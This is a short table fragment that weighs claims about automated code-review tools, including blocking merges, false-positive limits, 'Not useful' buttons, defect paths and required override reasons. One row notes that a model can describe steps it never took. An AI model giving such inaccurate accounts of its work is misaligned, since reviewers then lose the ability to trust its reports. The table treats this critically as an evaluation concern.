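| Blocks suit serious defects that people merge despite a warning | Plausible for rejections | A mistaken rejection that blocks a merge delays sound code like any other mistaken block |
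| At most 10% of warnings should be effective false positives | Doubtful | The limit does not count wrong approvals, and a tool that must judge every change can't stay silent when unsure |
| A "Not useful" button reveals bad checks | Doubtful for approvals | Nobody reports a missed defect that they haven't noticed |
| Showing the path to a defect helps people judge a warning | Doubtful for approvals | An approval has no single path to show, and a model can describe steps it never took |
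| Requiring a reason makes people think before overriding | Doubtful | It did not seem to help in hospitals, and Gao and colleagues required reasons with all three displays, so they could not measure the effect |
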